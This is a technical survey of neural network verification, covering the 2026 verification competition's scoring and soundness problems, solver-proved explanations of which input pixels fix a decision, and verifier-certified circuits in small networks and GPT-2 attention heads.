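The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, tests a small classifier rather than a language model. Its developers took sentences from two datasets, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one of medical questions, and generated paraphrases of each. They used a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn the paraphrases into lists of numbers, then drew the smallest box containing each sentence's paraphrases. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box. The proof succeeded for 418 boxes, and the other 662 each had a counterexample. A proof covers any new paraphrase whose numbers fall inside the box, but it can't guarantee that they will, because it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond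 to any real sentence.

The work closest to a proof about a language model's internals is still Zhang and colleagues' study of first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 small.

Several proposers also had to alter their networks before a verifier could handle them. The object detector in the YOLO benchmark has a much smaller core than the original. In nn4sys, the benchmark for computer systems, a single large network replaces the tree of small ones used to look up database entries. LSNC-ReLU approximates a drone's physics with a small neural network, so its proofs of stability apply to that approximation and not to the equations of motion.

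None of the benchmark descriptions includes a question about a hidden neuron or a circuit. However, the new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one query to refer to several networks, as comparing a circuit with the full network requires. Until now, researchers had to merge the two into one network by hand.

### Where a false proof can go unnoticed

Counterexamples are easy to check, but a verifier that reports "proved" usually gives no evidence that others can check. The organisers therefore rely on disagreement between tools to catch false proofs. If one tool reports "proved" and another produces a valid counterexample, the first loses 150 points. If nobody finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a correct one.

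No tool found a valid counterexample in four of the 24 benchmarks: VGG-16, the vision transformers, YOLO and nn4sys. A program that returned "proved" for all 484 of their queries would have received full marks. These four benchmarks account for 401 of α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs, and they include the largest network and the main test of attention.

This makes it hard to interpret one result from ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, at least 77 more than any other tool. It settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 classifier queries and gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team had removed queries with known counterexamples when it built the transformer benchmark, and warned that the benchmark might therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a much better way to handle attention, but the scoring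 can't distinguish that from a bug. Ladner and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

The competition accepted some answers as proofs even though the tool's developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". The tool, SobolBox, runs the network on many well-spread inputs, uses an optimiser to look for the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if those stay within the limit. The competition credited it with 204 proofs, 115 of them for ACAS Xu. On the image generators, SobolBox was credited with nine, more than any other tool, but it also gave two wrong answers. NNV and its successor n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

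The published totals of wrong answers don't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples. The difference matters to users because they can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. Agate, an early prototype, had the most wrong answers by far, 955, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, including 86 on safeNLP. Without the penalties for wrong answers, NeuralSAT would have come third instead of fourth.

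### Tests with known answers

A better test of soundness uses queries with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. Each formula is encoded as a network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a tool from the University of Kent, answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT proved only 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases but made no mistakes. CORA gave one wrong answer, on a satisfiable formula. SuperSimple gave 14, although it computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is also built. So a sound method and a widely used library don't guarantee that a tool's answers are correct.

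The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to test whether a verifier overlooks rare violations in networks with realistic inputs, which SAT ReLU doesn't test. The team trained the networks to have counterexamples that gradient-based searches have trouble finding, so an unsound verifier may "prove" a property that the team knows is false. The 2026 version contains 60 queries about two image-style networks.

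SuperSimple's gradient search found none of the hidden counterexamples, as the benchmark's designers intended, and neither did CORA. Both left those queries unanswered, as a sound verifier should when it finds nothing. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, at least seven of them on queries for which α,β-CROWN had a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the main track was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team built. Without the penalty, it would have placed first on that benchmark.

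These results are fairly reassuring about the leading tools. Among roughly 1,200 queries with a counterexample, α,β-CROWN received a penalty on one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT on none. But most of those counterexamples are easy to find, and neither benchmark contains attention layers. The organisers still score both benchmarks by disagreement between tools rather than by the known answers, which they say they will explore using in future.

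### Rounding errors

Some disagreements can't be clearly settled, because computers round numbers. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so it rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics card may add the terms of a neuron's input in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines. A counterexample that barely exceeds the limit on one machine may not exceed it on another.

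Rounding can also make a proof false. If the largest possible output is 1.00000001, a verifier that works in 32-bit numbers may compute it as 1 and conclude that the output never exceeds 1. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. PyRAT's developers say that rounding cannot make its proofs false when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics card, so this guarantee may not cover all of its answers.

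Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance, which meant that even a true property could have an accepted counterexample. In the running example, f(x) never exceeds 0.5, so the property f(x) ≤ 0.5 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 0.5 counts as a violation because its output is within 0.0001 of the forbidden range. One tool could prove the property while another submitted x = 0.5 as a counterexample, and both would be correct under the rules.

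The 2026 rules are stricter. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof lose no points.

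Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn full points. On a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples for the other 16, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. The organisers must have accepted both a proof from α,β-CROWN and a counterexample from Vibecheck on at least one query. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that standardising the software makes such borderline verdicts reproducible but can't make them independent of the implementation. The reference program also rounds, while many verifiers assume exact arithmetic.

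None of this matters much for properties that hold with a comfortable margin. It matters most in a search for a claim's limit, such as the largest perturbation that a circuit can tolerate, because the search ends right where the property stops holding.

### Proofs that someone else can check

Users would not have to trust a verifier if it delivered a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. For the running example, the certificate that f(x) ≤ 0.6 can be very short. Recall that f = p − 2q, with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and suppose that p − 2q > 0.6 for some x. The certificate splits on the first neuron and gives a contradiction for each case:

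- If the neuron is off, p = 0. Adding 2 times the inequality q ≥ 0 to −2q > 0.6 gives 0 > 0.6.
- If it is on, p = x. A ReLU is never below 0 or below its input, so q ≥ 0 and q ≥ x − 0.5. Adding both of these to x − 2q > 0.6 gives 0.5 > 0.6.

The verifier had to search for the split and the multipliers (2 in the first case, 1 and 1 in the second). The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything, that each inequality is true of the network, and that the sums are correct. It needs no graphics card or clever search, so its code can be short enough for people to inspect or even prove correct. It can also calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors.

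A certificate grows with the number of cases it covers. Zhou and colleagues' proof about a drone controller involved 1.1 billion subproblems, and a certificate with a billion cases would fill 100 gigabytes even at only 100 bytes per case. In deeper networks the certificate must also justify the limits on the hidden neurons, since the inequalities for later layers depend on them. Better bounds reduce both the time needed to find a proof and the size of its certificate.

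Tools in the competition must submit the inputs behind their counterexamples, but they don't yet have to submit certificates for their proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs as a longer-term goal and cite research on generating them by several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers. ACT already has a check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' actual values with the limits it has computed. If a verifier computed an upper limit of 0.4 for q, running the example network at x = 1 would expose the error, since q is 0.5 there. This check finds only the errors that show up on the sampled inputs.

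Even a correct certificate may not prove what the user intended, for two reasons. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, the certificate applies to an idealised network, while the program people run still rounds. The verifier may also have misread the query. The competition's original query format had no formal definition, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages, and every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in it.

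## Using solvers to prove which inputs fix a decision

People who think the field needs stronger solvers argue that researchers can pose the question "why did the network decide this?" to a verifier like any other query, and that this will work on larger networks as verifiers improve. Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev have used logic solvers to explain the decisions of machine learning models since 2019. Clark Barrett's group at Stanford and Guy Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also explain decisions, using verifiers built for neural networks.

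*VeriX*, from Barrett's group, illustrates the harm an unproved explanation can do with the example of a dermatologist who uses a diagnosis model. According to an explanation, the diagnosis depends only on the patient's skin lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. The explanation is wrong and hides a bias. A proved explanation would have to include skin tone, as long as the proof lets skin tone vary.

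*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that explanations can be computed in polynomial time for several kinds of model other than neural networks, and that solvers have computed explanations for fairly complex ensembles even though the problem is hard in general. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) and *VeriX* both predict that their methods will scale as verification tools do.

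### Freeing one feature at a time

Let x be the input, S a set of its features, and ε the largest change allowed in any feature outside S. S is a sufficient explanation if every input x′ that meets these two conditions gets the same label as x:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other feature i

Marques-Silva uses a stricter definition without ε, in which the other features can take any value in their domain. He calls S an *abductive explanation* if it is sufficient and removing any one feature from it would make it insufficient.

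The standard way to find such a set is the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in x.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the decision can change if this feature varies together with all those already freed.
3. If the decision can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

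Testing each feature once is enough. Freeing more features later only adds inputs to the region, so the counterexample that forced the algorithm to keep a feature is still in the region at the end.

Suppose a model computes the score 2·x₁ + x₂ − x₃, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and decides "positive" if the score is above 0.5. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 3. The algorithm first frees x₃, letting it take any value in its range, and the score can fall only to 2. It then frees x₂ as well, and the score can fall only to 1, which is still above 0.5. If it also freed x₁, the score could fall to −1, so x₁ stays fixed and the explanation is {x₁}.

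Starting with x₁ gives a different explanation. With only x₁ free, the score can't fall below 1, so x₁ stays free. Freeing either x₂ or x₃ as well could bring the score down to 0, so the algorithm keeps both fixed, and the explanation is {x₂, x₃}. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) calls a set *minimal* if no feature can be removed from it, which is true of both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. It reserves *minimum* for the smallest possible set, which here is {x₁}. Finding a minimal set takes one query per feature, while finding a minimum set can take exponentially many.

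The example also shows why the algorithm has to free features cumulatively. Any one of the three can vary alone without changing the decision, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that none of them matters. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) warns against this mistake in methods that try to free several features in parallel.

Since the order affects the result, *VeriX* begins with the features that seem to matter least. To rank them, it blackens or inverts one pixel at a time and measures how much the network's confidence changes. In the three-feature example, moving x₁ to the opposite end of its range lowers the score by 2, while moving either of the others lowers it by 1. x₁ therefore comes last, and the algorithm finds the smallest set. On MNIST, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this ordering and 294 with a random one. If the verifier is complete, it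 also provides a counterexample for each pixel in the explanation. In the example, the counterexample for x₁ is (0, 0, 1), which scores −1.

### From 20 neurons to 230,000

Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran the first experiments on neural networks in 2019. According to *VeriX*, their networks had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished two MNIST digits. The free features could take any value. Marques-Silva concedes that there has been no observable improvement since then for explanations of this kind. Later work on neural networks mostly limits how far the free features can move.

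*VeriX* set the limit at 5% of the brightness range for MNIST. Its network was hardly bigger than those of 2019, with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, but it recognised all ten digits. Each explanation took 175 seconds on average. For a small convolutional network that recognises traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, the limit was 0.5%, and each explanation took 14 minutes and contained 357 of the 1,024 pixels on average.

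Barrett's group also explained networks with up to 106,416 ReLUs by using bound propagation without splitting. The largest network took almost two and a half hours per explanation. Because this method is incomplete, its explanations are larger than they need to be. On the small MNIST network, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation the queries need. In 2023, Shahaf Bassan and Katz proposed ways to reuse verification results and proved bounds on the size of the explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues describe that method as significantly slower than VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ uses binary search to free batches of pixels.

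*Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network before querying it, a technique called abstraction-refinement. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1 within the region, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 3 and −2. Together they contribute between 0.94 and 1.04, so the method can remove both and add that interval to the next neuron's input instead. For each label, the reduced network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score in the current label's range is at least as high as the highest score in every other label's range, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

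A failed check on the reduced network may only mean that the ranges are too wide, so the method runs the original network on the counterexample. If the label changes, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the method restores some neurons and checks again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time until the full network is restored. The final explanation is the same as the deletion algorithm's, provided that the verifier can resolve the queries on the full network.

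This cut the average time for an MNIST network with 1,400 hidden neurons from 208 seconds to 122, and the time for a traffic sign network from six and a half hours to just under three.

Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once by adding up how much each could lower the score. In the three-feature example, the score starts at 3 and has to stay above 0.5, so the freed features together must lower it by less than 2.5. x₁ can lower it by up to 2, and x₂ and x₃ by up to 1 each. Starting with the features that can lower the score least, the method frees x₂ and x₃ and leaves only x₁ fixed, without a separate query for each feature. Real networks aren't linear, so the method takes each pixel's maximum reduction from CROWN's linear bounds, which can overstate it. To tighten the bounds, it first computes them with only a few pixels varying at once, and it recomputes the reductions after each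 round.

On a convolutional MNIST network, the method reduced the average explanation from 160 pixels with VeriX+ to 122, and the average time from 57 seconds to 5.6. On one of two traffic sign networks, it was ten times faster than VeriX+, but its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

Successive queries in the deletion algorithm usually differ by only one or a few features, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses work from each query in the next. The verifier starts from the case splits it made for the previous query. It searches for a counterexample starting from the input that came closest to changing the label last time, and varies only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, the complete method was up to 16 times faster than earlier algorithms running on the same verifier.

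The choice of solver can matter as much. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) explains the decisions of networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent. A search with a SAT solver took hours. An SMT version was significantly faster because it avoided statements about all possible values of a set of variables.

The MNIST results below come from different machines and different regions, so they show the range of what researchers have tried but can't be used as a ranking.

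| Source | Network | Largest change per free pixel | Average explanation, out of 784 pixels | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriX* | 20 hidden ReLUs | 0.05 | 181 | 175 seconds |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | 1,400 hidden sigmoid neurons | 0.01 | 204, if stopped after 100 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | Convolutional | 0.05 | 122 | 5.6 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | Convolutional, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

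The last row is the least encouraging. De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per query and averaged over three images. The verifier found no counterexamples, so there was no evidence that the decision depended on any of the 452 pixels. Explanations improve as verifiers improve, but each query a verifier can't settle adds a pixel to the explanation, whether or not the network uses it.

### How heuristic explanations fared

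Anchors, a widely used explainer from 2018, samples changed versions of an input and looks for features that almost always preserve the label. SIS, from 2019, also searches for a sufficient set of features without proving that it is sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested both on 100 images from each of three datasets, using the same small regions as for its own explanations. On each dataset, at most 25% of either method's explanations were sufficient. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 3% for Anchors and zero for SIS. Anchors took about a second per image, compared with 20 minutes for the proved explanations. But on MNIST, SIS took 323 seconds, more than twice as long as the proof.

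*VeriX* reports a different test of Anchors, but the results are harder to interpret. Barrett's group kept the pixels in each explanation fixed and overlaid the rest of the image with other images from the same dataset. The label survived all 1,000 such changes for only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations. The network classified one altered "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. But an Anchors explanation is only meant to preserve the label *almost* always, and the test counted a single failure in 1,000 against it. The comparison also credits VeriX with 100% because of its proofs, but these cover only changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel, not overlaid images.

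Programs that compute proved explanations can also have bugs. Marques-Silva cites work that found some in publicly available programs and says the guarantees matter only if people can check the implementations.

### Large explanations and tiny regions

De Palma and colleagues call explanations that contain more than half of an image too large to be meaningful. But some of the size may reflect how the network works. *VeriX* found that its MNIST explanations include many dark background pixels. For a handwritten 1, some of these pixels had counterexamples that the network labelled 8, 5 or 2. The network was relying on the absence of ink, which a person looking only at the digit's strokes would miss.

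De Palma and colleagues respond by dividing the explanation into pixels with a counterexample and pixels whose queries timed out. After a timeout, the usual algorithm fixes the pixel for all later queries. Their version marks it "unknown" and lets it keep varying, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the average MNIST explanation then had 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown ones, and the time fell from four hours to 74 minutes. A reader can concentrate on the 207, but a counterexample for one of them may also depend on changes to unknown pixels. In their nine-feature illustration, the usual algorithm proves that one feature can vary safely, while the new version finds a counterexample for it.

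Smaller regions make the queries easier but the guarantee weaker. In the three-feature example, if no feature can move by more than 0.6, the score never falls below 0.6. The decision is safe even with all three features free, so the explanation is empty. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* used a limit of 0.001 for its CIFAR-10 network because the network was not very robust. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so the smallest possible change is about 0.004 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A proof with a limit of 0.001 therefore covers no other image that such a file can store.

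*VeriX* defends limited regions by arguing that allowing every possible input is unnecessary and unrealistic. It also lets the user see how the explanation depends on the limit. For an image of a 0, Barrett's group lowered the limit from 100% of the brightness range to 5% and coloured each pixel by the limit at which it became free. Some pixels could take any value, while others couldn't change by even 5%, and the shape of the 0 was visible in the pattern. With a limit of 1%, every pixel was free.

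This makes the choice of region visible, but the user still has to match that region to a real risk. *VeriX* also explains a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and suggests that a 5% limit covers modest changes in brightness due to weather. But weather would also change the pixels in the explanation, which the proof holds fixed. To cover that case, a verifier would have to let every pixel vary.

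Another objection is that these explanations treat all wrong labels alike. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network could most easily mistake for "no passing", though mistaking it for a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. An explanation that covers every wrong label may mostly reflect the easier, less dangerous mistake. The paper's tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by their influence on a wrong label that the user chooses. It then finds a set of top-ranked pixels that can all vary within the allowed limit without changing the network's answer to that label.

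ViTaX's guarantee lets the chosen pixels vary and keeps the rest fixed, which is the reverse of a sufficient explanation. A sufficient explanation could also target one mistake if "60 km/h" were the only output defined as unsafe. Any set of fixed pixels that rules out every wrong label also rules out this one, so the smallest set that rules out "60 km/h" can't be larger than the smallest set that rules out every wrong label.

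## Using solvers to prove which parts of a network do the work

The deletion algorithm also works on the parts of a network. It removes a neuron instead of freeing a pixel, then uses a verifier to check whether the rest still behaves like the full network. The parts it can't remove form a circuit. Hadad and colleagues describe their work as the first to use a verifier for this. Two of them, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, also worked on the proved explanations in the previous section.

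### Circuits found by sampling

To find a circuit the ordinary way, a researcher chooses a behaviour, collects some inputs that show it, and decides which parts of the network to treat as components. These can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network slides across an image. The researcher then removes one component at a time, usually starting near the output, and leaves it out if the network's output on the collected inputs stays close to the original.

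Researchers remove a component by patching it, which means replacing its output with another value, and the result depends on the value they choose. Zero is the simplest choice, but a neuron may never output zero on real inputs, so later layers could receive values unlike any from training. Some researchers use the neuron's average over many inputs, and others use its value on a different input. Either way, they test the circuit on a limited number of inputs and replacement values.

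The one-neuron circuit from the running example, ReLU(x), would pass a thousand such tests if every sample were below 0.5. Above 0.5, its error is 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is 0.2 at x = 0.6 and reaches 1 at x = 1, twice the network's largest output.

Somani (2026) ran into this problem in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* when searching a language model the size of GPT-2 for circuits that choose the correct closing quotation mark or bracket. In three rounds of tests with criteria fixed in advance, small circuits were right on almost all new prompts, but never all of them. For brackets, the only circuit that made no mistakes contained all 144 of the model's attention heads.

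### One query for the network and the circuit

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *input-robust* if it stays close to the full network throughout a region Z, usually a set of small boxes around a few images. Let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit with everything else patched to a constant, and δ the tolerance. The requirement is:

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

The verifier checks this on the combined network with a shared input, which Hadad and colleagues call a siamese encoding. For the running example, it computes

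p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 0.5), f = p − 2q, and c = p′ = ReLU(x)

and the query asks whether any x between −1 and 1 makes f and c differ by more than 0.1. The verifier can answer with x = 0.6 and reject the circuit, which is faithful only up to x = 0.55, where the error reaches the tolerance.

Stacking makes the query harder than the size of the circuit suggests. Suppose x lies between −1 and 0.4. The second neuron is then always off, and since p and p′ are the same function, the error is exactly zero. But a verifier that bounds p and p′ separately can't use the fact that they are equal. Interval bounds put each of them between 0 and 0.4, which allows an error as large as 0.4. The best linear bounds reduce this to 0.29, which is still above the tolerance. The verifier therefore has to split at x = 0 to prove that p and p′ are equal.

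An input-robust circuit may still depend on the constant used for patching. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, *patching robustness*. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, and the components outside it take the values they would have on another input z. Its output must stay within δ of f_G(x) for every z in Z. In the encoding, the full network runs on z and passes the values of the removed components to the circuit. A version of the encoding with three copies covers both guarantees at once.

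The circuit is again the first neuron, and at x = 0.6 the network outputs 0.4. Patching the second neuron's value with zero changes the output to 0.6, an error of 0.2. If the patch is instead the second neuron's value on any input z between 0.55 and 0.65, that value lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and the output between 0.3 and 0.5, so the circuit passes with a tolerance of 0.1. If z can be anything from −1 to 1, the error can reach 0.8.

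So the test is stricter when the region is wider. If z had to equal x, every removed component would keep its true value, and a circuit with no components would pass. Hadad and colleagues had to exclude one run in which the procedure returned an empty circuit.

### Certified circuits on four small networks

The experiments used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds per query. The MNIST network has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons, ten outputs and 10,479 parameters. The layers add up to 34 neurons, although the paper says 31 in one place. The other three networks are convolutional, and only their filters count as components. One is a residual network for CIFAR-10 from the 2021 verification competition, one recognises traffic signs, and one estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

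For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three test images that the network handled correctly, all from the same class if the network was a classifier. The sampling method checked each removal on those three images, while the certified method checked it on every image within a box around them. Within the box, each pixel could change by up to 0.015 for CIFAR-10, 0.01 for MNIST, 0.005 for the taxiway and 0.001 for traffic signs. Both methods patched the removed components with zero.

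| Task | Components | Sampled circuits: average size | Sampled circuits: share robust | Certified circuits: average size | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Taxiway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

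The certified circuits are all robust, since the algorithm removes a component only after a proof that the circuit stays robust without it. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but on CIFAR-10 each took about 50 minutes to find, roughly 13,000 times as long as a sampled one.

The sampled circuits were tested for agreement on only three images, which is an unusually weak test. A gradient search for counterexamples inside the boxes would probably have exposed many of the bad circuits within seconds. The low percentages therefore show that agreement on three images proves little, but not how much a proof adds to careful testing. They also exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time while checking a sampled circuit.

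Larger regions soon make the circuits too big to be useful. On MNIST, raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. None of the sampled circuits was robust at 0.05. As with pixels, a component stays in the circuit if its query times out, which may account for some of the 28.8 neurons.

For the classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compared only the score of the correct label, with a tolerance of 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Another label can still score higher, so a certified circuit can classify the image differently from the network. On MNIST, they also tried requiring the correct label to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. The certified circuits then averaged 12.0 neurons and the sampled ones 5.2, and 73% of the sampled ones were robust. When they required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the original,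 the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons, and only 6% of the sampled ones passed.

For patching robustness, the baselines were circuits found by patching with zeros or averages, and between 33% and 63% of them passed, depending on the network and the patching method. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. This can happen because patches from nearby images are close to the true values, as in the running example. When the patches came from a region five times as wide, the certified circuits grew to 23.2 neurons. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits contained 65.6 of the 72 filters. The percentages for that network leave out the 31% of cases that timed out.

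### Four meanings of "smallest"

Researchers want small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. Its output combines six components by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

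Equal components cancel out, so the network computes x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also computes x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | What must be true of the faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
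| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why local minimality is weak. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct. (Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

For 34 neurons, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries, while the deletion algorithm needs 34. Repeating the deletion algorithm until no more neurons can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes up to 595 queries.

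For pixels, a single pass gave a set from which no more pixels could be removed, because fixing additional pixels never invalidates an explanation. But adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the running example with x between 0.9 and 1, the two neurons almost cancel and f lies between 0 and 0.1. With zero patching and a tolerance of 0.1, the empty circuit passes because it always outputs 0. The first neuron alone outputs at least 0.9 and the second alone outputs −0.8 or less, so each fails. The deletion algorithm starts with both neurons and can't remove either, so it returns the full network.

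A test of faithfulness is *monotonic* if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single sweep over the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that a test combining input and patching robustness is monotonic if the patches come from a region Z′ that contains Z and the activations are "closed under concatenation". This means that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and others from another, a single input in Z′ can produce the whole combination.

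Adding a component to a circuit replaces that component's patched value with its true value. Under these conditions, the smaller circuit has already passed with the true value as one of the possible patches, so the larger circuit can't produce any new output.

The closure condition is strict, and even the running example violates it. The first neuron is 0 at x = 0 and the second is 0.5 at x = 1, but no x gives both values. As a result, monotonicity fails. Suppose Z and Z′ are both the interval from −1 to 1, and the tolerance is 0.5. In the empty circuit, both neurons take their values from some z′, so the output is f(z′). Since f always lies between 0 and 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.5 and the empty circuit passes. If the first neuron is added, the circuit can be run on z = 1 with the second neuron's value taken from z′ = 0. The output is then 1, but f(1) is 0, so the error is 1 and the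 larger circuit fails. In trained networks, many neurons depend on the same pixels, so their values will often be linked too. Hadad and colleagues met the first condition by allowing changes of 0.012 for patches and 0.01 for inputs, but that doesn't ensure the closure condition holds.

Checking every combination of components to find the smallest circuit would take far too long, so Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. With a monotonic test, a group is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness. Suppose removing *a* breaks faithfulness, and so does removing *b* and *c* together, or *c* and *d* together. Every faithful circuit must then include *a*, at least one of *b* and *c*, and at least one of *c* and *d*. The smallest set that meets these conditions is {*a*, *c*}.

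This is called a minimum hitting set. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but existing solvers often do it quickly. The verifier then checks whether {a, c} is faithful. If it is, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If it isn't, some blocking sets are still missing, but every faithful circuit must have at least two components.

On the MNIST network, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which can take 6,579 queries per image. They ran 14 processes in parallel and limited the experiment to 50 images. No circuit from the deletion algorithm was smaller than the hitting set, and some were the same size. The circuits that matched it are the smallest possible if the test is monotonic and every blocking set comes from a counterexample. A query that reaches its 30-second limit doesn't show that removing the group breaks anything.

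### Attention heads in language models

Hadad and colleagues did not test their method on transformers, which they say remain a major challenge for verifiers. They expect the method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

In language models, Zhang and colleagues certify a narrower property: which word gets the most attention from a head. Their method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weight on one word lies between 0.5 and 0.7, on a second between 0.3 and 0.5, and on a third between 0.2 and 0.4. The first and third words together take at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first word always leads by at least 0.2. If the method ignored the sum, the ranges would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5.

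Zhang and colleagues certify a group of heads on a sentence only if every head passes. The two duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small fail as a pair on 59 of the 60 sentences because the weaker head fails. Another pair in the same layer passed on all 60 at a perturbation size of 0.001, twice the size used for the first pair, and on 54 at 0.002. But these certificates concern where each head's attention goes, and they don't show that the heads together produce the model's answer. The perturbations are also tiny, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token (a word or piece of a word) with another.

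Somani used an SMT solver to prove that, in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark for all 128 possible inputs. The solver also proved that each connection is necessary for at least one input, though this doesn't rule out a smaller circuit. As Somani points out, running the circuit on all 128 inputs would establish the first claim just as well. The solver adds more by proving that no small change to the circuit's final activations alters the decision.

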